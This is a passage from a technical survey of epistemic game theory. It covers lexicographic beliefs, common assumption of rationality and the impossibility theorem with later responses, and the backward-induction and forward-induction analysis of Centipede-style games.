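- For every choice of Bob's that is optimal for some cautious type expressing up to n-fold assumption of rationality, whether or not that type is in the model, Ann deems possible a type of this kind for which the choice is optimal.
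- Ann deems every pair consisting of such a type and a choice optimal for it infinitely more likely than every other pair.

A type expresses common assumption of rationality if it expresses n-fold assumption of rationality for every n. Perea reports that the choices optimal for such types are exactly the iteratively admissible ones. He calls the two conditions that define n-fold assumption "richness" and "optimality".

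Richness replaces completeness, so the model needs enough types to support each relevant choice, but not every possible belief. In Game 3, D is optimal for a cautious Ann who considers R before L. Bob must therefore deem possible a type of Ann's for which D is optimal. Type b₁ in the one-type model fails this requirement because it deems only a₁ possible. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) notes as an advantage of Perea's approach that common assumption of rationality can hold even in finite models.

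Full belief only restricts which of Bob's types Ann may deem possible, so she can satisfy n-fold full belief by considering a single suitable type. N-fold assumption of rationality includes a richness condition, which requires her to deem certain types possible, so she can violate it by considering too few. In the one-type model of Game 3, both a₁ and b₁ express common full belief in caution, but neither expresses even 1-fold assumption of rationality. Type a₁ fails because R is optimal for some cautious Bob but not for b₁.

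Under Liu's definition, Ann fully believes in a property of Bob's type, such as caution, if she rules out every type without it. Assumption applies to sets of choice-type pairs. Ann can assume such a set and still consider other pairs possible, as long as they come later in her lexicographic belief.

One can check full belief by following the arrows from type to type within the model. Checking richness also requires considering types outside the model, because one has to know which choices could be optimal for a suitable type in any model of the game. Finally, (n + 1)-fold full belief refers only to types with n-fold full belief, while (n + 1)-fold assumption refers to types with up to n-fold assumption, so the assumption hierarchy is cumulative, as in the original theory.

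Perea's version also gives a different result in Battigalli's game, because it allows measures to overlap and compares pairs one at a time. Suppose Ann's first measure gives probability 1/2 each to C and R, and her second gives 0.2 to L, 0.3 to C and 0.5 to R, all with the same cautious type of Bob's. Under the first measure, all three of her strategies have an expected utility of 2. Under the second, D has an expected utility of 2.2, while U and M have 2. She considers C and R before L, as the second condition requires, even though both appear again alongside L. Ann can therefore choose D while fully believing that Bob is cautious. The original definition does not allow this if caution means full support.

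## The impossibility theorem and the answers to it, 2008 to 2023

In a complete type structure, the order of assumption of rationality needed to reach iterated admissibility depends on the game. Brandenburger and colleagues wanted one condition that would work in every finite game, and common assumption of rationality was the natural candidate. Their impossibility theorem is an obstacle to using it, and several later papers avoid this obstacle, each by changing a different part of the framework.

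### The theorem

An infinite type structure includes a notion of which types are close to each other. The structure is continuous if close types have close beliefs. Brandenburger and colleagues require this only of types with full support. Two lexicographic beliefs are close if they have the same number of measures and each measure in one is close to the corresponding measure in the other.

The theorem is that in a complete and continuous type structure, no state satisfies common assumption of rationality unless both players are indifferent. A player is indifferent if their choice never affects their own payoff, so the theorem covers practically every game of interest. Continuity looks like a harmless technical condition. The structures that Brandenburger and colleagues built to prove that complete structures exist are continuous, and so are the standard "universal" structures for ordinary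 probabilities.

### Running out of levels

As before, Bob's R₁ is the set of his rational strategy-type pairs, his R₂ is the set of pairs in R₁ whose type assumes that Ann is rational, and so on. Under common assumption of rationality, Ann assumes every one of these sets. Suppose each set is noticeably smaller than the one before. With three measures, Ann can assume R₁ and R₂ by arranging her belief like this:

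| Ann's measure | Bob's pairs |
|---|---|
| First | those in R₂ |
| Second | those in R₁ but not in R₂ |
| Third | those outside R₁ |

To assume R₃ as well, she must deem the pairs in R₃ infinitely more likely than the other pairs in R₂, which requires a fourth measure placed before her current first one. Assuming R₄ would then require a fifth. Common assumption requires her to assume infinitely many such sets, but a lexicographic belief has only finitely many measures.

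Infinite sequences of measures would not obviously help. A sequence with a first measure but no last one adds less likely levels, whereas Ann needs more likely ones. Brandenburger and colleagues suspected that the impossibility arises because a player has an initial hypothesis at all. They did not know whether the theorem would still hold if beliefs could lack a first measure.

In some structures the sets stop shrinking. In the one-type structure for Game 3, R₂ and all later sets equal R₁, so Ann can assume all of them with two measures. In a complete structure the sets shrink at every order, even after the players' strategies have stopped changing. To see why, take a pair of Ann's in Rₘ and add a new measure at the start of her belief. The new measure gives each of Bob's strategies the same probability as her old first measure did, but puts all of that probability on strategy-type pairs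 that are in Bob's Rₘ₋₁ and not in his Rₘ. Her strategy remains optimal, because her strategies rank the same under the new measure as under the old first one. She still assumes all of Bob's sets up to Rₘ₋₁, but she does not assume Rₘ, because her first measure gives it probability zero.

A complete structure contains a type with this longer belief, so some of Ann's pairs are in Rₘ but not in Rₘ₊₁. Bob can consider such pairs when we repeat the construction for him at the next order. The process starts with the types that lack full support, for which every strategy counts as irrational.

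### Where continuity enters

This argument has a gap, because Ann can sometimes assume two different sets at the same level. Suppose her only measure spreads probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1. She assumes the set of all these numbers, but she also assumes the set without 1/2, because that set still has probability one and its intersection with any interval still has positive probability. If we go on to remove 1/3, 1/4 and so on, she assumes every resulting set at her first level. If R₁, R₂ and the later sets shrank only in this way, she could assume infinitely many of them at a single level.

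The closure of a set is the set together with all points arbitrarily close to it. Brandenburger and colleagues show that a player can assume two sets at the same level only if they have the same closure. In the example, removing single numbers never changes the closure. To prove the theorem, they have to show that the closures of the sets in the hierarchy keep shrinking, and they use continuity to do this.

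If Ann is not indifferent, one of her strategies is strictly worse than another under some first measure. A strict difference in expected utility remains after a sufficiently small change in the measure, and in a continuous structure all sufficiently close types have similar first measures. The strategy is therefore irrational for an open set of types, and the pairs that combine it with these types lie outside the closure of Ann's R₁.

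Next, suppose Bob has a rational pair whose type gives this region positive probability under its first measure. Nearby types also give the region positive probability, and none of them assumes that Ann is rational, because a type that assumes an event must give it probability one at the first level. Bob's pair is therefore in his R₁ but outside the closure of his R₂. The same argument applies to Ann at the next order, then to Bob again, and so on. Each player would need infinitely many levels to assume all of the other's sets.

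In their supplement, Brandenburger and colleagues also explain the result by comparing assumption with strong belief, which Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi introduced in 2002 for games in which players move in turn. A player strongly believes an event if she gives it probability one after every observation that is consistent with it. Common strong belief in rationality is possible in a complete and continuous structure, because anything Ann can observe in the game that is consistent with every finite order of Bob's reasoning is also consistent with its limit.

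Full support is more demanding, as if Ann needed a conditional belief for every open set of Bob's pairs, including sets she could never observe. One of these open sets is, roughly, the event that Bob's reasoning stops at some finite order. Conditional on this event, Ann should still believe that Bob satisfies the first order, because the event doesn't exclude it. For the same reason, she should believe that he satisfies every higher order. But then she believes that his reasoning never stops, which contradicts the event she conditioned on.

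### Why common full belief does not run out of levels

Common full belief in caution never requires a new level, because Ann only has to rule out the types that lack a property, not rank the others. The two measures in Liu's model of Game 1 are therefore enough for every order of belief.

Adding types to Liu's model does not affect this. Ann's original type still considers only Bob's original type possible, and vice versa, so both still express common full belief in caution even if some of the new types are careless. A player with full support, however, must give every added region of types a place somewhere in her belief. The theorem depends on requiring both that Ann leave out no region of Bob's types and that she rank his types by how far their reasoning goes. Perea's finite version of assumption avoids the problem by relaxing the first requirement.

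### Weak assumption

In an early response to the theorem, *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, Barelli and Galanis (2010) took it to suggest that players must have prior knowledge of each other to arrive at iterated admissibility. Iterated admissibility would then be a stronger concept than the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, which needs no such knowledge. They turned to a different notion of rationality. Other authors stayed closer to the original framework and asked which part of it led to the impossibility.

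Yang (2015), in *Weak assumption and iterative admissibility*, changed the definition of assumption. Under the original definition, Ann must consider every part of an event infinitely more likely than the event's complement, where a part is any nonempty intersection of the event with an open set. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, explain that Yang counts only intersections with strategy cylinders as parts. A strategy cylinder contains every strategy-type pair in which Bob's strategy belongs to a given list, whatever his type. To weakly assume that Bob is rational, Ann must take into account every strategy that he could rationally play, but not every open region of types for which he could rationally play it.

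A finite game has only finitely many strategy cylinders, so once the set of Bob's remaining strategies stops changing, further distinctions among his types require no additional levels. Yang proved that common weak assumption of rationality is possible in a complete and continuous structure and yields exactly the iteratively admissible strategies. A single structure works for all games with the same strategy sets.

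The weaker definition still handles the example that Brandenburger and colleagues used to justify their condition on open sets. In that example, Ann gives probability zero to the single pair in which Bob rationally plays C. This pair is the only part of the event that Bob is rational that lies within the cylinder for C, so Ann does not even weakly assume that event.

Assumption in the original sense applies to any kind of uncertainty, whereas weak assumption requires us to say which features of a state are strategies. That requirement seems a minor drawback in a game, where Ann's payoff depends on what Bob does and not on his type. But weak assumption gives up part of the idea that a cautious player rules nothing out, since Ann may neglect some of Bob's possible types.

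### Hierarchies that no type can represent

Lee (2016), in *Admissibility and assumption*, kept the original idea of assumption but applied it to belief hierarchies instead of types. A hierarchy for Ann lists her belief about Bob's strategy, then her belief about his strategy and his belief about hers, and so on. It is coherent if each belief agrees with the previous ones wherever they overlap. Game theorists normally use types as shorthand for such hierarchies, but Lee found that some coherent hierarchies of lexicographic beliefs do not correspond to any type.

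An example in Lee's earlier working paper, *Conditional Beliefs and Higher-Order Preferences* (2013), helps explain how this can happen. Ann is certain that Bob will play L. Under her first hypothesis he has one belief about her, and under her second he has another. Her two measures are the same if we consider only Bob's strategy, so one is enough to describe her preferences, but she needs both if we consider his strategy and belief together.

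In the same way, her third-order belief can need three measures, her fourth-order belief four, and so on. Each of these beliefs is a finite sequence, and they all agree. But a type has a fixed number of measures, so it cannot generate beliefs that need more and more of them at higher orders.

Common assumption of rationality requires this kind of growth. Lee showed that common assumption of rationality is possible in a canonical space containing all the coherent hierarchies and that it leads to iterated admissibility. According to Keisler and Lee, no type can represent the hierarchies that satisfy it, so the result does not contradict the impossibility theorem. In such a hierarchy, Ann has an ordinary lexicographic belief at every finite order, but no finite sequence of measures describes what she thinks about Bob's whole hierarchy. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether one thinks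 a player must have a belief about the opponent's whole hierarchy or only a belief at each finite order.

### Allowing measures to overlap

Dekel and colleagues examine another possible cause of the impossibility, the requirement that the measures in a lexicographic belief must not overlap. Besides their general objections to it, they point out a tension within the original theory. Beliefs about strategy-type pairs satisfy the requirement, but the beliefs about strategies that they imply often do not. In Game 3, for example, Bob's strategy R is rational for some types and irrational for others, such as those that expect Ann to play M. In a complete and continuous structure, an Ann who assumes that Bob is rational must consider R with the first kind of type at an early level and with the second kind at a later one. R therefore appears at two levels even though no pair does, so the theory requires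 overlap in beliefs about strategies while prohibiting it in beliefs about pairs.

The effect of lifting the ban on overlap was not clear in advance. If players can hold more beliefs, more strategies can be rational. But assumption is not monotonic, so when more strategies are rational for Bob, fewer may be consistent with Ann's assuming that he is rational. Dekel and colleagues found that the main results still hold once the definition of assumption allows for overlap. Common assumption of rationality still corresponds to self-admissible sets, and finite orders of assumption in a complete structure still correspond to rounds of iterated admissibility. The impossibility theorem also still holds, so the ban on overlap is not its cause.

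They obtained the same results with a definition of assumption that Asheim and Dufwenberg had proposed in 2003, based on weak dominance. Under this definition, Ann assumes an event if she prefers one bet to another whenever the first weakly dominates the second on that event. In the earlier example, where her measures are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the original definition implies that she does not assume the event consisting of the first two states. She does assume it under the new definition, because her first measure already makes her prefer any bet that weakly dominates another on those states. The two definitions agree for finitely many states when the measures have full support and do not overlap.

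### Complete structures without continuity

Brandenburger and colleagues left open whether common assumption of rationality is possible in a complete structure that is not continuous. Keisler and Lee proved that it is. Their first theorem implies that every finite game has a complete structure in which some state satisfies common assumption of rationality. They also proved that in any such structure, the strategies consistent with common assumption of rationality are exactly the iteratively admissible ones. Their definition of completeness is slightly stronger, since it requires a type for every lexicographic belief without overlap, but this does not affect the interpretation.

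The proof of the second theorem reverses the argument about running out of levels. Suppose one of Ann's types assumes all of Bob's sets R₁, R₂ and so on. Because her belief has finitely many levels, she must assume infinitely many of these sets at the same level. Each set contains the next, so she assumes every set from some order M onward at that level. These sets therefore all have the same closure.

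Sets of pairs with the same closure involve the same strategies, because no pair is close to a pair with a different strategy. Bob's strategies in the limit are therefore the same as his strategies in every set from order M onward. By the earlier theorem about finite orders, these are the strategies that survive the corresponding rounds of iterated admissibility. Since they no longer change, they are the iteratively admissible ones. The same argument applies to Ann's strategies.

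To prove the first theorem, Keisler and Lee choose the sets in the hierarchy first and assign beliefs to the types afterward. In a simplified picture of how they choose the sets, the points of a square represent those of Bob's types whose best choices are compatible with every order of reasoning. The types whose reasoning stops at order m lie on one horizontal line, with a different line for each m. Every other point is a type whose reasoning never stops.

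Any open region that touches one of the lines also contains points between the lines, so Ann can give every open region positive probability while giving the lines probability zero. With one such measure, she assumes infinitely many sets in the hierarchy, as in the example where we removed single numbers from an interval.

The remaining step is to give each type a belief that fits its group. Keisler and Lee sort all lexicographic beliefs into groups that correspond to the groups of types. One group contains the beliefs without full support. Others contain the beliefs that make a particular set of strategies optimal and assume the chosen sets only up to a particular order. The beliefs in the remaining groups assume all the chosen sets. The Borel isomorphism theorem, a result from set theory, provides a one-to-one matching between each group of types and the corresponding group of beliefs.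 Every belief then belongs to a type, so the structure is complete, and the chosen sets are the ones that the definition of the hierarchy produces. But the matching does not preserve closeness, so two neighboring types can have entirely different beliefs and the structure is not continuous.

### Degree of caution

By comparing structures that have the same types and beliefs but different open sets, Keisler and Lee cast doubt on an early interpretation of the impossibility theorem. It held that complete and continuous structures contain too many belief hierarchies for common assumption of rationality. This suggests that common assumption is possible in discontinuous structures because they leave out some of those hierarchies.

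The choice of open sets determines what a player must consider. The measure that spreads probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1 has full support if the open sets are the usual ones. If we also declare the set containing only 1/2 to be open, the same measure no longer has full support, because it gives that set probability zero. The new open set makes the standard for ruling nothing out stricter. Keisler and Lee say that a structure with additional open sets requires a greater degree of caution.

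They prove that any type structure becomes continuous if one adds suitable open sets. If we do this to a complete structure that admits common assumption of rationality, the new structure is complete and continuous, so by the impossibility theorem no state in it satisfies common assumption of rationality. Yet it has the same types, beliefs and hierarchies as the original, so the number of hierarchies cannot explain why common assumption is possible only in the original. In the picture of the square, declaring every line open would have a similar effect. Ann would have to give each line positive probability, and she would again need a separate level for every order if she were to assume all the original sets.

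Greater caution can only shrink the set of rational pairs, since fewer beliefs have full support. But it also changes what the players have to assume about each other, so it does not simply remove states from the hierarchy. Keisler and Lee show that if two complete structures differ only in their open sets and their hierarchies differ at some order, then at every later order neither structure's set contains the other's. They also show that adding open sets to a complete and continuous structure never makes common assumption possible if neither player is indifferent. They leave open whether removing open sets can always make it possible.

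### Whether topology should matter

One can fairly object that a topology, meaning a collection of open sets, should not determine how far players can reason, because types are only labels for beliefs. Two analysts could agree about every belief Ann and Bob might hold, at every order, and still disagree about whether common assumption of rationality is possible, because they chose different open sets of labels. Keisler and Lee acknowledge that other well-known conditions do not behave this way. The topology affects common belief in rationality and common strong belief in rationality only by determining which sets players can assign probabilities to, so changing the open sets has no effect if players can still assign probabilities to the same sets.

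They respond by treating the open sets as part of the description of the players. The open sets specify which possibilities a cautious player must take seriously, and need not reflect which types have similar beliefs. A small collection of open sets can define caution and assumption, and a larger one can define continuity. This makes the theory consistent, but the modeler must then justify a particular degree of caution. That justification is hard to find in the construction itself, where Keisler and Lee choose the open sets so that types whose reasoning stops at a high finite order are negligible.

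Yang's approach is closer to Keisler and Lee's than it first appears. If the only open sets of types were the empty set and the set of all types, the open sets of strategy-type pairs would be exactly the strategy cylinders, and assumption would become weak assumption. Keisler and Lee note that such a topology does not meet the technical requirements of the original framework, so they need a more elaborate construction. In both approaches, Ann can reason to the limit because she does not have to consider every distinction among Bob's types.

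Keisler and Lee also state a requirement that applies to assumption, weak assumption and strong belief alike. Each event that Ann must take into account has a highest order of reasoning by Bob that is consistent with it, possibly infinite. Reasoning to the limit is possible only if all the finite highest orders stay below some fixed number. With weak assumption this always holds, because there are only finitely many strategy cylinders. In a complete and continuous structure, by contrast, every finite order is the highest one consistent with some open set.

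### One structure for all games

The structure that Keisler and Lee construct depends on the game's payoffs, because these determine which sets of strategies remain optimal at each order. If Ann's payoffs change, the structure may have to change too, even if the strategies do not. Keisler and Lee therefore do not claim to have found the uniform foundation that Brandenburger and colleagues wanted. They leave open whether, for given finite strategy sets, a single complete structure admits common assumption of rationality in every game with those strategies. Yang's model and Lee's model both work for all such games, but Yang's uses a weaker notion of assumption and Lee's uses hierarchies that types cannot represent.

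Keisler and Lee explained why this matters in an earlier version of *Common Assumption of Rationality* (2011). A theorist can compare all complete structures and observe that wherever common assumption is possible, it leads to iterated admissibility. But a player considers only the states in her own structure, which is already adapted to the game. Keisler and Lee also announced a partial solution, a larger model that contains, for every game, a suitable complete structure whose states represent common knowledge that the players are playing that game. The July 2023 version omits this construction and leaves the question about a single complete structure open.

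## Backward induction in games with perfect information, from 1995

In the games discussed so far, Ann and Bob choose without seeing each other's moves. If they move in turn, Bob may see Ann make a move he gave probability zero. He then needs a new belief about what she will do next, which depends on whether he doubts her rationality or only his earlier view of what she expected. This problem takes its simplest form in games with perfect information, where each player sees all earlier moves.

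### Game trees and Game 4

A game tree starts at a first node, or decision point, with a branch for each action open to the player who moves there. Each branch leads to another node or to an ending with a payoff for each player. Backward induction begins at the last nodes, finds the best action at each, replaces the node with the payoffs from that action, and repeats until it reaches the first node. If no player has the same payoff at two different endings, there is only one best action at each step.

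*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) introduced the Centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Game 4 is a three-move version with payoffs from *Respect for Public Preferences and Iterated Backward Inference* (Schulte, 2003). Ann's payoff comes first.

| Node | Player | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
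| First | Ann | 1, 0 | to the second node |
| Second | Bob | 0, 2 | to the third node |
| Third | Ann | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |

Ann would stop at the third node, because she gets 3 from stopping and 2 from continuing. At the second node, Bob would then get 1 from continuing and 2 from stopping, so he would stop. Ann would therefore get 0 from continuing at the first node, so she stops there and gets 1. Both players would do better if each continued at their first opportunity, whatever Ann did at the third node.

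Rosenthal thought that players should treat such a game like a one-person decision problem, assigning a probability to every later choice and then working backward. On this view, Ann should continue if she thinks Bob will continue with a probability above 1/3, since she can then expect more than 1 by stopping at the third node. Whether she should stop at once depends on which beliefs about Bob are reasonable.

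In normal form, Ann has three strategies: O (stop at once), IO (continue, then stop) and II (continue twice). A full strategy would also specify Ann's choice at the third node even if she stops at the first, but in that case the choice never affects the payoffs. Bob's strategies are o (stop) and i (continue).

| Game 4 | o | i |
|---|---|---|
| O | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| IO | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |
| II | 0, 2 | 2, 4 |

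### Aumann's theorem and the surprising move

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction in games with perfect information and no ties. In his model, a player is rational if there is no node, even one that play never reaches, at which she knows that another strategy would give her a higher payoff from there on. In Game 4, a rational Ann would stop at the third node. Bob knows that she is rational, so he would stop at the second. Ann knows that he would, so she stops at the first.

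Philip Reny and others objected that Ann's continuing would be evidence against these assumptions, since she would have stopped if they were true. Once she continues, Bob has to give up something he assumed, perhaps that she is rational. If he concludes that she will foolishly continue again, he should continue too, expecting to collect 4. If Ann foresees this, it is rational for her to continue at the first node and stop at the third, which gives her 3.

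Aumann's model does not explicitly represent how players revise their beliefs, so Dekel and Siniscalchi place it outside their own framework. In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath modeled belief revision explicitly by giving each player a conditional probability system, which specifies a belief at every node. In his theory, a player is rational if her strategy is optimal, given these beliefs, at every node that the strategy allows play to reach. Ben-Porath assumed common belief in rationality only at the start of the game and left open what players believe after a surprise.

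Dekel and Siniscalchi use types to show how Reny's story fits this theory, and the same beliefs work in Game 4. Suppose Ann expects Bob to continue and therefore plays IO. Bob is initially certain that she expects him to stop and will therefore stop at once. If she continues, he comes to believe that she is irrational and will play II, so he plans to continue. At the start, each is certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of this, and so on. Yet the game ends with payoffs of 3 and 1. Ben-Porath proved that in perfect-information games without ties, his conditions allow exactly the strategies that survive the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure.

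### Game 4 with lexicographic beliefs

The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure first deletes II, which IO weakly dominates. Bob's i survives because it gives him the same payoff as o if Ann plays O. O and IO also survive, since O is Ann's best reply to o and IO is her best reply to i. The following model shows why all four remaining strategies are permissible.

| Type | Belief | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
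| Ann's a₁ | o, then i, both with b₁ | O |
| Ann's a₂ | i, then o, both with b₂ | IO |
| Bob's b₁ | O, then IO, then II, all with a₁ | o |
| Bob's b₂ | O, then II, then IO, all with a₁ | i |

All four types are cautious and have primary belief in the opponent's rationality, so they all express common full belief in both. Type b₂ corresponds to Reny's Bob. He is sure at his first level that Ann will stop, in which case his choice does not matter. His second level breaks the tie, and there he considers II before IO. Primary belief in rationality allows this order.

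Respect of preferences excludes b₂. Any cautious Ann prefers IO to II, because the two differ only if Bob continues, in which case IO gives her a higher payoff. Bob must therefore deem IO infinitely more likely than II for every type of Ann that he considers possible. At the first level where he considers Ann continuing, he considers only IO. Stopping gives him a higher payoff than continuing at that level, so he chooses o. Ann also respects Bob's preferences, so she expects o at her first level and chooses O.

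In Schulte's numerical example, Bob's first measure gives probability 1 to Ann stopping at once. His second gives probability 1 to IO, and his third gives 1/2 each to IO and II. His expected utilities are (0, 2, 2) for stopping and (0, 1, 2.5) for continuing, so he stops. If he learns that Ann has continued, conditioning removes his first measure and leaves the other two unchanged. He still stops, so his plan is optimal under the same initial belief both before the game and at his node.

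Iterated admissibility gives the same strategies, but by deleting weakly dominated ones in rounds. The first round deletes II. The second deletes i, because o weakly dominates it against O and IO. The third deletes IO, because only o remains for Bob, and against o, IO gives Ann 0 while O gives her 1.

Apart from the empty set, Game 4 has two self-admissible sets, {O} × {o} and {O} × {o, i}. Ann stops at once in both, but the second allows Bob to plan either o or i. The second set can arise if Ann has a single full-support type, which gives o probability 3/4 and i probability 1/4 at its first level. This type expects a payoff of 1 from O and 0.75 from IO, so continuing is irrational for her. A Bob who assumes that she is rational must consider O first, but he may rank the irrational strategies IO and II in either order. If the type structure also contained a type of Ann for which IO was rational,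 Bob would have to consider IO before II and would choose o.

### Strong belief

A player who is free to believe anything after a surprising move can stop believing that her opponent is rational as soon as one occurs. In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) instead required players to strongly believe in the opponent's rationality. A player strongly believes an event if she remains certain of it until the moves she has seen rule it out.

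Suppose Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational in Game 4. If she continues, he can still believe this, because a rational Ann who expects him to continue would play IO. He must therefore believe that she is playing IO, so he stops. If Ann is rational and believes that Bob reasons this way, she stops at once. This is an example of forward induction, in which a player looks for the purpose behind a surprising move instead of treating it as a mistake. Here it leads to the backward-induction outcome, even though Bob draws conclusions from what Ann has already done.

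Like assumption, strong belief does not carry over to larger events. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show this with a game in which one player can choose an outside option, and their argument also works in Game 4. If Ann is rational and expects Bob to stop, she stops at once, but either condition alone is consistent with her continuing. Bob can strongly believe that both conditions hold, because if she continues, they cannot both be true and he is free to conclude that she is irrational. But then he does not strongly believe the larger event that she is rational. Nor can he strongly believe both events separately, because after she continues he would have to be certain of both, although they cannot both be true.

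For this reason, Battigalli and Siniscalchi also build their hierarchy cumulatively. The first condition is that a player is rational. The second adds strong belief that the opponent is rational, the third adds strong belief that the opponent meets the second condition, and so on. When a move rules out a high level of sophistication, the player attributes to the opponent the highest level still consistent with the moves observed. Battigalli had earlier called this the best-rationalization principle.

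A four-move Centipede shows how a player falls back in this way. The first three stopping payoffs are the same as in Game 4. If Ann continues at the third node, Bob can stop for (2, 4) or continue for (5, 3). A rational Bob would stop there. If Ann strongly believes that he is rational, she would stop at the third node. If Bob strongly believes that she reasons this far, he would stop at the second. If Ann anticipates this, she would stop at the first. If she continues at the first node, Bob can no longer believe that she anticipated his stopping at the second. He can still believe that she is rational and strongly believes that he is rational, so he expects her to stop at the third node and stops at the second.

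In a type structure that contains every possible conditional belief, these conditions yield exactly the extensive-form rationalizable strategies, which Pearce defined in 1984. Pearce's procedure repeatedly deletes strategies that are not optimal under beliefs of this kind. If no player is indifferent between any two endings of a perfect-information game, the strategies that survive lead to the backward-induction outcome. Prudent rationalizability adds caution to Pearce's procedure. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe the best-rationalization principle as a strong assumption about how players revise their beliefs, and leave the user to judge whether it is plausible in a given game.

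### When the outcome is the same but the strategies differ

A game due to Reny separates the backward-induction outcome from the backward-induction strategies.

| Node | Player | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | 3, 0 | to the second node |
| Second | Bob | 1, 2 | to the third node |
| Third | Ann | 2, 1 | to the fourth node |
| Fourth | Bob | 0, 3 | 4, 0 |

In backward induction, the player stops at every node. Suppose that Ann continues at the first node and Bob still believes that she is rational. She cannot be planning to stop at the third node, since that would give her at most 2 and she could have had 3 by stopping at the first. She must be planning to continue twice, hoping that Bob will foolishly continue at the fourth node and give her 4. Bob should therefore continue at the second node and stop at the fourth, which gives him 3 instead of 2. If Ann foresees this,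 she stops at the first node, as in backward induction, but Bob's plan differs from his backward induction plan.

Iterated admissibility gives the same result. The first round deletes Ann's plan to continue and then stop, and Bob's plan to continue twice. The second round deletes Ann's plan to continue twice and Bob's plan to stop at the second node. The only plans left are Ann's plan to stop at once and Bob's plan to continue and then stop.

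This results from deleting all weakly dominated strategies at once. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, discuss a different order of deletion, which reduces every finite perfect-information game without ties to its backward-induction solution. In Reny's game, we can first delete Bob's plan to continue twice, then Ann's. Stopping at the second node now weakly dominates continuing for Bob, so we delete his plan to continue there. Last, we delete Ann's plan to continue and then stop. Both orders end with Ann stopping immediately. Battigalli (1997) showed that extensive-form rationalizability, iterated weak dominance and backward induction lead to the same play in generic perfect-information games, where payoff ties do not arise.

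Proper rationalizability supports the backward-induction plan for Bob in Reny's game. A cautious Bob prefers stopping at the fourth node to continuing there, so Ann considers his plan to continue and then stop before his plan to continue twice. She therefore prefers stopping at the third node to continuing. If Bob respects this preference, he considers her plan to continue and then stop before her plan to continue twice. He recognizes that both are mistakes, but he considers the smaller one first, so he stops at the second node. Under assumption of rationality, he reaches the opposite conclusion, because continuing twice is rational for some types of Ann, while continuing and then stopping is rational for none.

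Schuhmacher and Asheim proved that properly rationalizable strategies lead to the backward-induction outcome in every perfect-information game without ties. To see why, take a strategy of Ann's that reaches one of her last nodes and makes the worse choice there. Changing only that choice gives a new strategy that weakly dominates the old one, so a cautious Ann prefers it. A Bob who respects her preferences considers the new strategy before the old one. He therefore expects the better choice if play reaches this node, however unlikely he thinks that is. The same argument applies to the node before it, and so on back to the first.

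Schulte obtained a similar result from a weaker condition, under which players respect only those preferences that are common belief. The corresponding elimination procedure, Iterated Backward Inference, also applies to games with imperfect information. It gives the backward-induction solution in perfect-information games where this solution is unique. If two players choose simultaneously, it reduces to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure. Caution is therefore enough to justify one round of weak deletion at each information set, a set of nodes that the player who moves cannot tell apart. In a tree with perfect information, these single rounds together produce backward induction.

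Asheim and Perea took a more direct approach in 2005, assuming common full belief that the opponent would choose optimally at every node, even after an earlier mistake. They described players' beliefs with a lexicographic belief and a rule for how many of its levels the player uses at each node, after removing the measures that the observed moves have ruled out. Using only one level gives a conditional probability system, while using all levels means that unlikely possibilities can still break ties. Common full belief in optimal choice at every node implies backward induction in perfect-information games without ties, and it does not require caution.

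Perea's concept of common belief in future rationality, published in 2014, uses a similar idea. At each node, a player believes that the opponent will choose rationally from then on, whatever the opponent did before. In Reny's game, Bob expects Ann to stop at the third node even though it makes no sense for her to have reached it, so he stops at the second. Dekel and Siniscalchi note that Robert Stalnaker characterized backward induction similarly and traced the belief in later rationality to an assumption that past and future play are independent.

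The choice between these theories depends on whether Ann's past move is evidence about her next one. Under strong belief, Bob treats the move as evidence of a plan, whereas under belief in future rationality he treats it as irrelevant. Treating it as irrelevant is reasonable if she moved by mistake, but less so if she thought about the game as a whole. Observing the predicted play cannot show which theory is right, because under both Ann stops at the first node and Bob never has to move.

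### Ties and small type structures

The no-ties condition is necessary because rationality does not determine which of two equally good actions a player takes. Suppose Ann can stop and get 1, or let Bob choose between an ending that gives her 0 and one that gives her 2. If Bob gets the same payoff from both endings, backward induction does not give a unique outcome, and no condition on his rationality can change that.

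Two weaker conditions often suffice. A game has no relevant ties if a player who decides between two endings is never indifferent between them. It satisfies transfer of decision-maker indifference if, whenever the deciding player is indifferent, everyone else is too. Guarino (2023) assumes only that players rank the outcomes, without numerical payoffs, and defines a forward-induction procedure for such games called Iterative Conditional B-Dominance. This procedure selects the unique backward-induction outcome under a similar condition.

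Even without ties, self-admissible sets do not always give the backward-induction outcome. They do so in Game 4 because it has no other Nash equilibrium outcome. Consider the same tree with these payoffs:

| Node | Player | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | 2, 3 | to the second node |
| Second | Bob | 3, 1 | to the third node |
| Third | Ann | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

Ann would stop at the third node, so Bob would stop at the second. Under backward induction, Ann therefore continues at the first node and gets 3. But {O} × {i}, in which Ann stops at once and Bob plans to continue, is also a self-admissible set. If Ann expects Bob to continue, she stops at once and gets 2. If Bob expects her to stop at once and ranks II ahead of IO, he plans to continue. In a type structure with only these types of Ann and Bob, neither IO nor II is rational for Ann, so Bob can assume that she is rational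 and still rank II ahead of IO. A complete type structure also contains types of Ann for which IO is rational. If Bob assumes that she is rational, he must then rank IO ahead of II and stop, which gives the backward induction outcome.

Strong belief faces the same difficulty in small type structures, and Dekel and Siniscalchi describe the general pattern. If a perfect-information game satisfies transfer of decision-maker indifference, rationality and common strong belief in rationality always lead to the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if the game has no relevant ties and each strategy in a Nash equilibrium is optimal for some conditional beliefs at every node it reaches, then some type structure supports that equilibrium. A result of Brandenburger and Friedenberg implies a similar relationship for common assumption of rationality. An analyst who does not know which types the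 players consider can therefore predict a Nash outcome, but not always the one that backward induction selects.

### How strong belief relates to assumption

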